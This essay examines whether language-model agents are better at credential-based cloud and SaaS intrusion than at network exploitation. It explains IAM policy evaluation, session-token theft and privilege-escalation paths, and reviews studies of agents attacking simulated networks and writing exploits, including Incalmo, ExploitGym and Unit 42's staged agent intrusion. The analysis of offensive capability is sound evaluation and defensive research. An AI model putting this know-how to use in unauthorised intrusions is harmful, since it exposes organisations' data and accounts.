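# Whether cloud and identity attacks suit language-model agents better than network exploitation

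## How a cloud intrusion differs from breaking into machines over a network

In cloud computing, customers rent computers, storage and software over the internet from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A cloud intrusion is the unauthorised use of what a customer has rented. Some intruders get in by exploiting software flaws, as they have long done on companies' own networks. Many instead find a valid password or key, query the provider's documented interfaces to see what it gives access to, and use the results to reach the data. Some people in AI security argue that AI agents are unusually well suited to this kind of work, and that the usual tests of AI hacking, which mostly simulate machines on networks, therefore miss much of what agents can do.

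### The control plane

A cloud customer never touches the provider's hardware. To start a server or add a user, the customer sends a request to an API, a documented interface through which one program sends requests to another. *Control planes and data planes*, from the documentation of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses the term control plane for the administrative APIs that create, describe, change, delete and list resources. The data plane does each service's everyday work. Launching a server is a control-plane action, while the running server and the reading and writing of stored files belong to the data plane. An intruder usually wants something in the data plane, such as a customer database, and uses the control plane to find it and gain access to it.

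AWS's *How IAM works* describes two checks that almost every request must pass. Authentication establishes which principal is calling. A principal is any identity that can make a request, whether a person's user account, an application, or a role that people and programs take on temporarily. The caller proves its identity with a credential, which is a password, key or token. Authorisation then determines whether that principal may do what it asks. The rules for this are called identity and access management, or IAM. Each request includes the action, the resource, the principal and context such as the time and the caller's network address, and the provider checks all of it against the policies that apply. The provider denies the request unless at least one policy allows it, and other policies can override that permission.

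Neither check establishes who is holding the credential. A long-term access key is a pair of character strings, and anyone who copies it from a laptop or a code repository can send requests that the provider matches to the original principal, with all of that principal's permissions. Customers can make a stolen key less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, or by attaching what AWS's *Processing the request context* calls a condition, an extra constraint that a request must meet. Unless someone has set up these protections, a valid credential is enough to act.

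What the intruder can do then depends on the credential's permissions, which are often broader than intended. A misconfiguration is a setting that works as written but grants access its owner did not intend. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm, reports finding software integrations that needed very little access but held keys with broad privileges. For example, an integration meant only to read logs might also be able to delete storage. A software update does not fix this, because the software is working as configured.

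### Identity providers and single sign-on

Companies also rent applications for email, sales records, document signing and other tasks, which the vendor runs and employees open in a browser. This is called software-as-a-service, or SaaS. So that employees don't need a separate password for each application, a company usually uses an identity provider, a service that signs users in and confirms their identity to other applications. Okta and Microsoft's Entra ID are common examples.

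In a typical single sign-on setup, the employee signs in to the identity provider, ideally with a second factor such as a phone or a security key. When she opens an application, it sends her browser to the identity provider, which confirms who she is. The application then starts a session, and her browser keeps a token that stands in for the password until the session ends. Cloud accounts can work the same way, so a single sign-in may give access to the control plane as well as to the sales records.

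A thief who takes over an employee's session with the identity provider can open every application the employee could, without breaking into each one separately. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes a series of such data thefts under the ShinyHunters name, none of which relied on a security flaw in a vendor's product. The attackers phoned employees, persuaded them to give up their single sign-on credentials, registered their own devices as the second factor, and then entered the victims' SaaS applications.

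Applications also hold tokens for one another, which let a sales tool, for example, read a customer's records without a person present. Mandiant notes in *M-Trends 2026* that such tokens and session cookies often stay valid after the user logs out, and that using a stolen one does not trigger a second-factor prompt. In one 2025 campaign, intruders stole these tokens from a single SaaS vendor and used them to export data from its customers. However, a session reaches only the applications its owner could use, tokens can expire, and careful companies require users to sign in again before sensitive actions.

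### Two intrusions, stage by stage

Suppose two intruders want the same company's customer database. One uses network exploitation, which means gaining control of machines by abusing flaws in software that can be reached over a network. The other has found an access key that a developer left in a public code repository. Both must go through roughly the same stages, including privilege escalation, which is gaining greater permissions than those first obtained, and lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine, account or identity to another.

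| Stage | Network exploitation | Leaked key and control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Send crafted input to a flawed program on an internet-facing server and take control of the machine | Call the provider's API with the key, as its owner would |
| Discovery | Probe nearby addresses and infer from the replies which machines and software are there | Request lists of storage, databases, users and permissions |
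| Privilege escalation | Abuse a flaw in the operating system, or find an administrator's password | Find an over-broad permission and use it to gain a stronger one |
| Lateral movement | Log in to further machines, or exploit them, one after another | Take on roles in linked accounts, or use other keys found on the way |
| Data theft | Gather files from the machines and send them out through the network | Copy or export the data with the storage service's ordinary functions |

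Cloud and network intrusions differ most in what it takes to get in. The classic hard case on the network side is the memory-corruption exploit, which is input crafted to make a program overwrite its own memory and run the attacker's instructions. For example, a program might set aside a fixed space for incoming text but fail to check the text's length. Text that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. The attacker has to put the right value in the right position for the exact version of the program, on an operating system that shuffles its memory layout to make this harder. An error of a few bytes usually crashes the program and teaches the attacker little.

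Comparing a leaked key with a hand-built memory-corruption exploit compares the easiest way into a cloud with the hardest way into a network. Plenty of network exploitation does not require building such an exploit. Once somebody has written a reliable exploit, others can reuse it, and many serious flaws have nothing to do with memory layout. Of the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025, one let strangers upload files to a business server because the software did not properly check their authorisation, and another was a faulty authentication check in Oracle's business software.

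An intruder who has a valid credential needs almost no technical precision to enter a cloud account. Getting the credential is the hardest part, and may take a long search, a purchase from another criminal or a convincing phone call.

An intruder on a network has to infer what is there, because firewalls hide machines and replies are partial. A cloud account contains its own inventory, which an intruder can request if their key carries permission to list things. In a scenario that AWS uses to train investigators, the intruder lists the account's storage areas and three seconds later lists the contents of one of them. An intruder whose key lacks that permission has to test actions one at a time, but the failures are still informative, since a refusal can include the principal, the action and the resource concerned.

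Privilege escalation is the stage of a cloud intrusion that takes the most reasoning. In a network intrusion, an operating-system exploit again requires exact knowledge of versions and memory. Exploiting over-broad cloud permissions does not require byte-level accuracy, but the intruder has to work out what several policies allow in combination, and different people may have written those policies over some years. A correctly formed request can still fail because of a rule the intruder has not seen.

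The later stages can be very quick. After copying data out, the intruder in that scenario deleted three valuable files within 13 seconds. In another of AWS's scenarios, someone with a stolen password began deploying servers to mine cryptocurrency 50 seconds after the session started. AWS infers that both intruders used prepared scripts. Ordinary scripts therefore already handle the parts of a cloud intrusion that the intruder can plan in advance. A language model could add judgement about the parts that depend on what the particular account contains.

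### A difference of degree

It would be convenient if cloud intrusions used credentials and network intrusions used exploits. Neither half is true.

Many cloud intrusions begin with a software flaw. In a third training scenario from AWS, the intruder finds a web application that can be tricked into making requests on an outsider's behalf, and uses it to fetch the temporary credentials of the server it runs on. The intruder then uses those credentials to sign in and make API calls. This intrusion belongs in both columns of the table because it starts with exploitation and continues as identity abuse.

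How often cloud intrusions begin with identity problems depends on which cases one counts. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) gives two sets of figures for the second half of 2025. In observed break-ins to Google Cloud customers, attackers got in through flaws in third-party software 44.5% of the time, weak or absent credentials 27.2%, and misconfiguration 21%. Credentials had led in the first half of the year, at 47.1%. In the cloud and SaaS cases that Mandiant's responders handled across providers, attackers got in through identity problems 83% of the time and software exploits 2%.

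The two counts probably differ because their samples contain different victims. Google's own count covers software that customers install and must patch themselves on rented servers, and it includes attacks by cryptocurrency miners who target any unpatched machine. Mandiant's count includes SaaS, where the vendor does the patching and customers are exposed mainly through their accounts. Its identity category is also broad, covering telephone fraud, compromised suppliers and malicious insiders as well as stolen keys. *M-Trends 2026* shows a similar pattern for the whole of 2025. According to SecurityWeek's summary, 23% of cloud intrusions began with telephone fraud, 16% with stolen credentials and 6% with exploits.

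Intruders on conventional networks have always stolen passwords as well as exploiting flaws. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a large annual study of breaches of every kind. The latest edition is the first in 19 years in which stolen credentials are not the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Exploited flaws now rank first, at 31% of breaches against 13% for credential abuse, according to Passwork's summary. Mandiant also puts exploits first across all its investigations, at 32%.

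But those figures cover only the first step. Once inside a network, intruders rely heavily on ordinary remote login. Mandiant's responders saw Windows remote desktop used in 22.1% of their 2025 investigations and Windows file-sharing and administration connections in 19.4%. These tools normally require an account, so an intruder who got in through an exploit often needs credentials to go further.

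Cloud and network intrusions differ mostly in what happens after entry. A cloud intruder can do nearly everything through one family of documented interfaces, acting under an identity the provider recognises. An intruder on a company's own network has to deal with a series of machines, each with its own software and ways of failing. However, a single intrusion may cross between the cloud and the company's network several times.

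### Agents, cyber ranges and the two claims

A language model by itself only produces text. A language-model agent is a model that surrounding software, called a scaffold, runs in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a goal, instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model writes out a tool's name and inputs, and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a message saying the task is finished or the time or money budget runs out. If the tools include a network scanner or a client for a cloud provider's API, the same loop can in principle carry out an intrusion.

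By September 2026, attackers had moved from asking chatbots for advice to letting agents orchestrate attacks, according to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). The questions here are which kinds of intrusion agents do best and whether anyone is measuring the right ones.

The usual tool for that is a cyber range, a simulated environment in which a human or AI attacker attempts a multi-step intrusion. Its builders set up the targets, plant weaknesses, choose a goal and measure how far the attacker gets. A range measures skill only at the tasks its builders included. A host-centric range is mainly networked machines, with little or no cloud control plane, so an agent may scan, exploit and log in to machine after machine without having to read an IAM policy.

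Two claims follow from this. The first is that agents are better suited to credential-based cloud intrusion than to network exploitation. Much of the argument for it comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 argues that cloud environments are particularly susceptible to autonomous attackers because every action has an API, callers can query the environment for details about itself, misconfigurations are common in complex accounts, and an agent with valid credentials looks like a legitimate user. Palo Alto Networks sells cloud security products, and the argument is based on the features of clouds, without a measurement of the same agent on both kinds of work. The intrusion Unit 42 staged also involved both kinds, since its agents scanned a network and exploited a web application before they held a cloud credential.

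The second claim is that host-centric ranges therefore understate what agents can do. This holds only if the first claim is true and the cloud work missing from those ranges requires abilities that their network tasks don't already measure. Those network tasks also involve finding and reusing credentials.

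## The case that cloud interfaces suit language-model agents

Unit 42 argued in April 2026 that clouds suit agents because every action has an API, callers can query the environment, misconfigurations are frequent, and an intruder with credentials looks legitimate. It also argued that agents handle structured interfaces well, and that an agent checking a complicated account systematically may find an attack path that human reviewers missed.

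Valid credentials disguise a script or a person as well as they disguise an agent, and prepared scripts already handle whatever an intruder can plan in advance. An agent could add judgement about the particular account, because in the cloud both the replies and the next request are labelled text that a language model can read and write. In Unit 42's own test, an agent singled out one dataset because its label included the word "production". A script could have done the same only if its author had thought to search for that word.

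Several properties of cloud interfaces could produce this fit, and each of them can hold or fail without the others.

### Text in, structured text out

A request to a cloud API is a short piece of text with named fields, and the reply is usually a labelled list. If this format helps, an agent should do better using the API than using the provider's website, where it has to read screenshots and click.

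Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, built four prototype agents to do routine administration on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One typed commands and another clicked through the web portal. When setting up rented servers, the command-line agent always succeeded and needed 1.6 steps on average, while the web agent succeeded a third of the time and needed 46 steps.

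The command-line agent did no better than the web agent on the other jobs. The two tied at 67% when changing existing servers. On monitoring, which meant looking up details such as a server's status, address and disks, the web agent succeeded every time and the command-line agent 80% of the time. Exploring an account, as an intruder would, is more like monitoring than setting up servers. The trials were small, and the two agents ran on different models, both now several generations old, but the results do show that a text interface isn't always better, even within a single cloud.

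Network attack tools mostly produce text as well, so the argument has to depend on the structure of cloud requests. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) isolated the effect of structure by giving six small or inexpensive models the same possible actions in two forms, either as named tools with labelled fields or as typed commands. If structure helped in general, the models should have scored higher with named tools throughout. On simulated household tasks, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with named tools and 56.7 with typed commands. On web shopping, it scored higher with named tools, at 64.4 against 59.5. The interface made a large difference, but the better form depended on the model and the task.

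How much each operation does may matter more than its format. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an agent for software engineering, treats making an agent combine many simple actions over several turns as poor design. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) supports this with a natural experiment in which the agent and its tasks stayed the same and only the software release changed. Agents did better with releases whose operations matched what users wanted to do and had clear descriptions. For one task in an old release of QGIS, a mapping program, the agent had to work out a long chain of poorly documented low-level calls.

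Cloud APIs are well described, but how much a single request can do varies. One request can return a full list of databases, while setting up a single resource may take what Yang and colleagues describe as a complex sequence of raw API calls.

### Public documentation and uniform interfaces

Providers publish manuals for their APIs, and customers have been writing tutorials and forum answers about them for years. A model trained on this material learns much of the interface before it accesses an account, so it should make fewer mistakes with popular services than with obscure ones. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) introduced a benchmark that could help test this, because it sorts AWS and Azure APIs by how often they appear in public sources. If a model that couldn't look anything up during the task were equally accurate on rare and common APIs, that would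 suggest that having documentation in the training data matters little.

But network attackers have documentation too. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a web application from its replies, recalled a flaw published in 2017 and wrote a working exploit without consulting a database. Even when a flaw is recent, the code changed in the vendor's published fix points to the mistake. As Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug". Cloud intrusion therefore has a clear advantage in documentation only over attacks that use undisclosed flaws.

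A better argument is that cloud interfaces are uniform. Every AWS customer uses the same control plane, so an agent that can list the storage in one account can send the same request in any other. A company's own network, by contrast, may contain any mixture of products, versions and firewalls. If uniformity is what helps, an agent developed on a few test accounts should perform about as well in an unfamiliar one. A sharp drop in performance would mean that the difficulty lies in each customer's policies and choices, which the shared interface does not standardise.

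There are reasons to expect at least some drop. Interfaces are uniform only within each provider, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google have different APIs. Specialised attack agents have also generalised poorly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on agents for penetration testing, which is authorised attack to find weaknesses. It found that restricting an agent to a fixed set of actions and checking its success automatically made it more efficient, but the gains were mostly limited to narrow classes of task.

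### Useful errors and forgiving inputs

When a cloud provider refuses a request, it usually returns a code and often a reason. Yang and colleagues found that their agents could sometimes use error logs to correct mistakes, but that errors on the web portal were harder to interpret. In Unit 42's test, the agent responded to an "Access Denied" reply by trying another route to the same data, which worked. If such messages help agents, agents should recover more often from an explicit refusal than from silence or a crash. If agents kept resending the refused request unchanged, that would be evidence against this explanation.

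Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that cloud errors can arrive late and be ambiguous. A failed change might mean that the agent's information was out of date, that another resource depended on the one being changed, that the customer had reached a quota, or that another operation was still in progress. The agent has to guess the cause to choose its next action. The paper is about administrators' agents that change shared resources. An intruder who only lists and reads resources would meet fewer of these problems, but one who creates a resource or changes a permission would face them too.

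Cloud requests also don't need the byte-level precision of a memory-corruption exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that, besides getting the bytes right, an exploit writer has to combine partial footholds and get past a series of defences.

If exactness is the obstacle, weaker models should fail at exploits long before they fail at cloud requests, and the difference should shrink as models become more precise. The difference does seem to be shrinking. On the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15 working exploits, and its later Mythos Preview produced 157. Exactness may therefore be more of an obstacle for cheap or older models than for the strongest ones.

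### What a failed step costs

An intrusion takes many steps, so small failure rates accumulate. If an agent has a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

If the agent gets two further tries at each step, and each try is independent of the others, a step fails only if all three tries fail. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%. Without the extra tries, the same agent would fail most of the time.

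Cloud accounts usually allow such retries. When a provider refuses a request to list or read something, the account stays as it was and the agent can send a corrected request. A failed memory-corruption exploit may crash the program it was meant to take over, leaving nothing to attack until the program restarts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt with an exploit, which makes stability important to people who buy and sell them. In ExploitGym, by contrast, agents can reset the target to a clean state. Some real services restart automatically after a crash, and many network attacks, such as trying a stolen password, don't crash anything.

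The jump to 99% depends on the tries being independent and failures being harmless. The table relaxes each assumption in turn, keeping the chance of success on a first try at 90%.

| Assumption | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 35% |
| Up to three independent, harmless tries | 99% |
| Up to three tries, but half of first-try failures have a cause that retrying cannot fix | 60% |
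| Up to three tries, but half of all failures end the intrusion | 58% |

In the third row, 5% of steps are assumed to be impossible for this agent however often it tries. The chance of meeting none of these in ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so more tries barely help. In the fourth row, each failed try has a 50% chance of ending the attack, either because the target crashes or because a defender notices.

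Real retries are closer to the third row than to the second. If a credential lacks a permission, it will still lack it on the next try. A model that has misread a policy may misread it again, especially since its earlier reasoning is usually still in its context. Unit 42 saw its agents fall into loops that a person had to break. One agent repeatedly spent time on a network address that a human observer could immediately see was irrelevant. Retrying helps most when the error contained new information or the agent switches methods.

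Some cloud retries also do damage. Li and colleagues give the example of two agents working on one server, where the first tries to delete it and the second tries to delete and recreate it. If the second agent acts first, the first agent's deletion fails, but it keeps retrying and eventually deletes the replacement. Even a harmless refusal can leave a record of an intruder's request that defenders may see.

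### The Incalmo experiment

The clearest evidence that an interface can determine whether an agent succeeds comes from attacks on networks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines, with known weaknesses such as unpatched software and passwords stored in plain text. The goal was to steal data in 10 of the networks and to gain full control of important machines in the other 30.

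Claude Sonnet 4 attacked every network in two ways. In one, it typed commands on an ordinary attacker's machine, following a prompt that a security expert had helped write. In the other, it used Incalmo, a scaffold that offers five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, escalate privileges, search a machine for information and take data out. The model chose the task and the target, then conventional software worked out the commands and, where necessary, picked a ready-made exploit from a library. Incalmo also kept a record, which the model could query, of the machines found so far and the possible routes between them.

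Each arrangement had five trials per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. The researchers counted a network as solved if any trial reached any of the valuable targets. The model solved 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and 3 with plain commands. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. On ten of the networks, small models using Incalmo solved nine, while larger models typing commands solved two.

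When models typed their own commands, 47–90% of their logged actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. For example, they guessed passwords on machines where that could not work. They also often chose a sensible step but got the command wrong, which prevented any later step that depended on it.

Incalmo gives a network some of the features of a cloud control plane: an inventory to query, a short list of named actions, and software that hides the underlying details. The same model did much better with Incalmo, which is good evidence that interfaces matter. This doesn't yet show which feature was responsible, because Incalmo also supplied the exploits and the expertise to use them.

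One follow-up test helps separate these. The researchers replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller predefined actions, such as reading a file or running a particular ready-made exploit. The models could still query the inventory and the possible routes. All ten models they tried failed on all ten networks. So a fixed list of actions with packaged exploits wasn't enough, and the models needed actions that each accomplished a larger part of the attack.

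This counts against the cloud argument, because many control-plane requests list one type of resource or read one policy, which makes them more like the 19 small actions than the five large ones. An intruder could build a scaffold that bundles cloud requests into larger tasks, but an intruder can do the same for a network, as Incalmo shows.

The trials also suggest that the chance of success varies by network, which matters for the retry arithmetic. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 of the 40 networks and in none on three, which puts its overall success rate between 75% and 88%. If every trial had had that same chance, Incalmo would be expected to fail all five on fewer than one network in 900, but it did so on three in 40. All three required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the models did not seem to grasp, even over five trials, that the two would give different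 results.

None of these tests included defenders, and all the weaknesses were publicly known. Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, also said in its June 2025 account of an earlier version that some of the tools were built with the test scenarios in mind.

Since then, models have become much less dependent on such help. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a command line and standard attack tools, it completed a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax in two of five trials. Sonnet 3.5 had stopped without finding the target machines in that simulation. But Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of nine ranges unless it had the specialised toolkit.

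By 2026 this had changed again. The UK government's AI Security Institute observed Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up as a standard agent loop with the usual attack tools and some specialised ones, rather than a planning layer like Incalmo's. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to clear both of the institute's ranges.

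The same trend appears in direct comparisons of scaffolds. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares five scaffolds on 104 web-security tasks. They completed between 27% and 39% of the tasks with the older model GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The best scaffold's relative lead over the worst fell from 44% to 22.5%. If a better interface mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, the benefit of a convenient cloud API should also shrink as models improve.

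Deng and colleagues also read 200 failed runs. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, wrong syntax, misread output or gaps in knowledge, all of which a clear and well-documented interface could reduce. The other 58% were planning failures, such as forgetting a credential found earlier or committing too soon to one route. Tool problems were the main cause of failure in tasks of one to three steps, but in attacks that chained five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of the failures came from planning. Cloud APIs may therefore help least in long intrusions, which are the ones that matter most.

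### Exploit writing is text with feedback too

Nearly all of the argument so far also applies to writing exploits. Source code is text, compilers report errors, and a debugger shows exactly what a program's memory contained when it crashed. Published exploits and technical explanations are in the training data. Exploit writers need more precision, but they also have better tools for checking it.

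In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Heelan went further and called exploit development the ideal case for automation. He gave agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different combinations of defences and goals. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in four. Most attempts took less than an hour, and the hardest took just over three hours and cost about $50 in computing. QuickJS is far simpler than the equivalent part of a web browser, so this result doesn't establish how agents would do against harder targets.

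Heelan argues that agents do well where they can search for a solution without human help and a fast, accurate test shows whether they have found it. Exploit writing meets both conditions, and the attacker can do all of it on a private copy of the software. But when an attacker moves through somebody else's systems and takes data out, at least part of the search has to happen in the real environment, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation.

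Private testing reverses the argument that cloud attacks are more forgiving of failed attempts. An agent writing an exploit can crash its own copy of the program a thousand times, using only computing time, and attack a victim only once the exploit works reliably. An agent in a stolen cloud account sends every request to the victim's provider. A refused request sets the attacker back less than crashing the victim's server would, but a failure in private testing sets the attacker back even less.

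Supporters of the cloud argument reply that an exploit practised on a copy of the victim's machine must eventually run on the real one, which may differ, and that the intruder must then still move through a live network. Someone who already holds a valid credential doesn't need an exploit. They can also practise using the provider's API in their own account, since the interface is the same everywhere. But they can't practise on the victim's particular combination of policies without first reading it, and those policies are the part of the account that varies most between customers.

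Training could matter as much as any feature of the interface. He et al. describe how developers now train models on hacking competitions, automatically rewarding a model whenever it solves a challenge. Exploit tasks suit this method because a program can check the answer. Developers could set up a similar check for cloud attacks by planting a secret in a simulated account and testing whether the agent retrieved it. Which kind of attack agents do best may therefore depend on which exercises their developers built, and a lead for either kind might not last long.

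Given a valid credential, a modest model can probably list resources, read the replies and use an obvious security mistake to reach the data more easily than it can write a new exploit. The case is strongest for this claim, which is narrower than Unit 42's. It is much weaker for the best models, which have improved quickly at exploits and can now get through some simulated networks without a simplified interface.

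Heelan suggests tracking progress on the live part of an intrusion by watching site reliability engineering, the work of keeping companies' production systems running. Like intruders, these engineers have to investigate unfamiliar systems where a single bad action, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. If companies succeed in selling agents that do this work with general-purpose models, he argues, the same models could probably automate more of what an intruder does after getting in. For cloud intrusion, the success of these agents may be a better indicator than exploit scores, since they would use the same control planes as an intruder.

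## The case that permissions and sign-in controls are hard for agents

A uniform interface makes a cloud request easy to write, but the customer's policies determine whether the provider allows it. One of the two main objections to the cloud argument is that agents are poor at working out what those policies permit, especially when reaching the data requires using several identities. The objection also covers sign-in controls that have no convenient API, such as a prompt on an employee's phone.

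### How a provider decides one request

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement covers certain principals, actions and resources, may add conditions, and has one of two effects, Allow or Deny. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, write the basic rule formally. Let q be a request and P a policy, treated as a set of rules, where each rule ρ either gives Allow, gives Deny or does not apply to q. Then:

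P grants q ⇔ (∃ρ ∈ P: ρ(q) = Allow) ∧ (∄ρ ∈ P: ρ(q) = Deny)

AWS permits a request only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. If no rule allows the request, AWS calls the refusal an implicit deny. A matching Deny rule is an explicit deny and overrides any number of Allows.

A real request usually has to get through several kinds of policy. AWS (2025) describes these layers:

| Layer | Where it applies | What it does |
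|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Grants permissions |
| Resource policy | A resource, such as a storage area | Can also grant permissions |
| Organisation-wide limits | The accounts of a whole company, or some of them | Cap what principals may do and what anyone may do to resources |
| Permission boundary | A user or role | Caps what the identity policy can grant |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Caps what that session may do |

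AWS first searches every applicable policy for an explicit deny and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise it goes through the layers. Within a single account, a grant in either the identity policy or the resource policy is usually enough, so the permissions from those two add together. The other layers only take permissions away. When the resource has no policy of its own, the result is an intersection:

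permitted requests = (identity policy ∩ boundary ∩ organisation limits ∩ session policy) minus explicit denies

A layer that the customer has not set up removes nothing.

Suppose Ana, who works for a museum, asks to read a file in a storage area called Reports. Her identity policy lets her read everything there, the organisation's limits allow all file reads, Reports has no policy of its own, and no policy explicitly denies the request. AWS still refuses it, because an administrator has given Ana's user a permission boundary that lists only a storage area called Exhibitions. The boundary caps her permissions, so omitting Reports is enough to block her. Anyone who missed the boundary would wrongly predict that AWS would allow the request.

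One more policy can reverse the result again. If Reports had a resource policy that granted access directly to Ana's user, AWS would allow the request, because within one account a boundary that merely omits a resource doesn't limit such a grant. If the policy instead granted access to a role that Ana takes on, and the role had the same boundary, AWS would deny the request. Requests between accounts follow different rules, and some services, including the one that manages encryption keys, have their own exceptions.

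An intruder may also be unable to read some of the layers. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* advises users to ask their organisation's administrator whether an organisation-wide limit is blocking a request, and an intruder can hardly do that. Sometimes the refusal reveals the limit anyway. In a scenario from Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a developer with full administrator permissions can't create an access key, and the error message identifies an organisation-wide limit as the reason. Someone who read only the developer's own policy would wrongly expect the request to succeed, however well they reasoned, but making the request once shows that it fails and why.

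### Explaining a policy and applying it

Vatsa and colleagues tested whether language models can apply the basic rule when given the whole policy. They asked models to predict the outcome of 20 requests for each of 587 AWS policies, including 41 originals from user forums. Half of the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would score 50%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored between 59.1% and 67.9%. The top score, from xAI's Grok 3, is what a model would get by working out about 36% of the answers and guessing the rest.

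The same models explained the policies fluently. In another part of the study, each model described a policy, rebuilt it from the description alone, and then described the rebuilt version. The reasoning models' two descriptions were 90.7–96.0% similar by an automatic measure of meaning, but this is only weak evidence that either was right, since a model can repeat the same mistake. The researchers therefore also used formal methods to check whether the rebuilt policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original. Grok 3's did 93.7% of the time and Claude's only 36.0%, although Claude's explanations were just as consistent.

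Oddly, Grok 3 rebuilt nearly all the policies exactly but still got about a third of the individual requests wrong. This may be because a model can turn each rule into a description and back without working out how the rules combine for a particular request. An intruder who wants to plan ahead needs to work that out.

Current models would probably do better on the same test, because the two models that can be matched to results in the study, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and are several generations behind. The 2025 models would probably have done worse on a real account, though, because each test involved a single policy, with none of the boundaries or organisation-wide limits that reversed the answer for Ana.

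More recent work points to improvement, but on a different task. In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models read the code, comments and documentation of 228 software projects and wrote test cases, each pairing a request with the decision the application should make. People reviewed 390 of these and judged 91.5–96.9% correct. The models chose their own test cases, which may have favoured easy ones. They also inferred what the developers intended, whereas an intruder needs to know what a policy actually permits, including where that differs from the intention.

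Other models in the same study wrote the access policies, and the researchers compared the policies' decisions with the test cases. Agreement depended heavily on the policy language. It was 98.2–99.6% in OpenFGA, where permissions follow from relationships such as ownership, 82.0–86.5% in Cedar, whose "permit" and "forbid" statements most resemble AWS's Allow and Deny, and 76.3–80.2% in Rego, where permissions follow from general logical rules. A disagreement could mean a mistake in either the policy or the test case, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the policies alone.

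### Paths across several identities

An intruder who finds one credential may well find others, each giving only a partial view of the account. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) argue in *SkyEye* that most existing tools miss attack routes because they examine identities one at a time. For example, one identity might be able to look up a role's permissions but not take on the role, while another could take it on but not look anything up. An intruder has to combine the two views to discover that the role is both useful and available. Roles can also take on further roles, sometimes in other accounts, so the permissions that matter may be several steps from the first credential.

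Each step in a route requires repeating the whole evaluation for a new principal with its own permissions boundary and session limits. If a model judged each step correctly 67.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get an entire five-step route right only about 14% of the time.

However, an agent can leave the tracing to ordinary software such as SkyEye, which combines the information available to several identities. Tracing is a search through a graph in which each identity is a point, with an arrow to every identity it can take on. The program starts with the identities it already has, adds every identity they can take on, and repeats until it finds nothing new. With n identities, it finishes within n rounds, no matter how many routes the graph contains.

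Software can also determine whether policies allow a particular request. AWS uses an internal tool called Zelkova, which translates policies into logical formulas that a solver can check exactly. A model that is bad at applying policies could therefore still run an effective intrusion if its scaffold included such a solver. But the solver needs the policies as input, and if the intruder's credentials don't carry permission to read them, some arrows in the graph will be missing or uncertain. The solver can then give the wrong answer even though its calculation is exact.

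Companies also have identities outside the cloud provider, and the same person may appear under different names in different systems. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can link these identities. The researchers work at Sola Security and used the company's own agent, running on four models from 2026. It had to answer 50 questions about a live company environment by querying records from eight platforms, including AWS, Okta, GitHub and the company's personnel system. One question was which former employees still had access to AWS.

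With no description of the database, the agent had to discover its tables by trial and error, and scored 0.53–0.58 out of 1 depending on the model. With the table layouts, a map of how records in different systems relate and some example queries, it scored 0.69–0.78 and needed about 70% fewer queries. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. (The paper gives two different scores for GPT-5.5 with full help, 0.69 and 0.74.)

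The relationship map helped less than the headline comparison suggests. Table layouts alone raised the scores by 0.07–0.11, and adding the map raised them by another 0.02–0.06. Part of the difficulty was therefore learning how Sola's private database was laid out, whereas a cloud provider publishes the details of its API.

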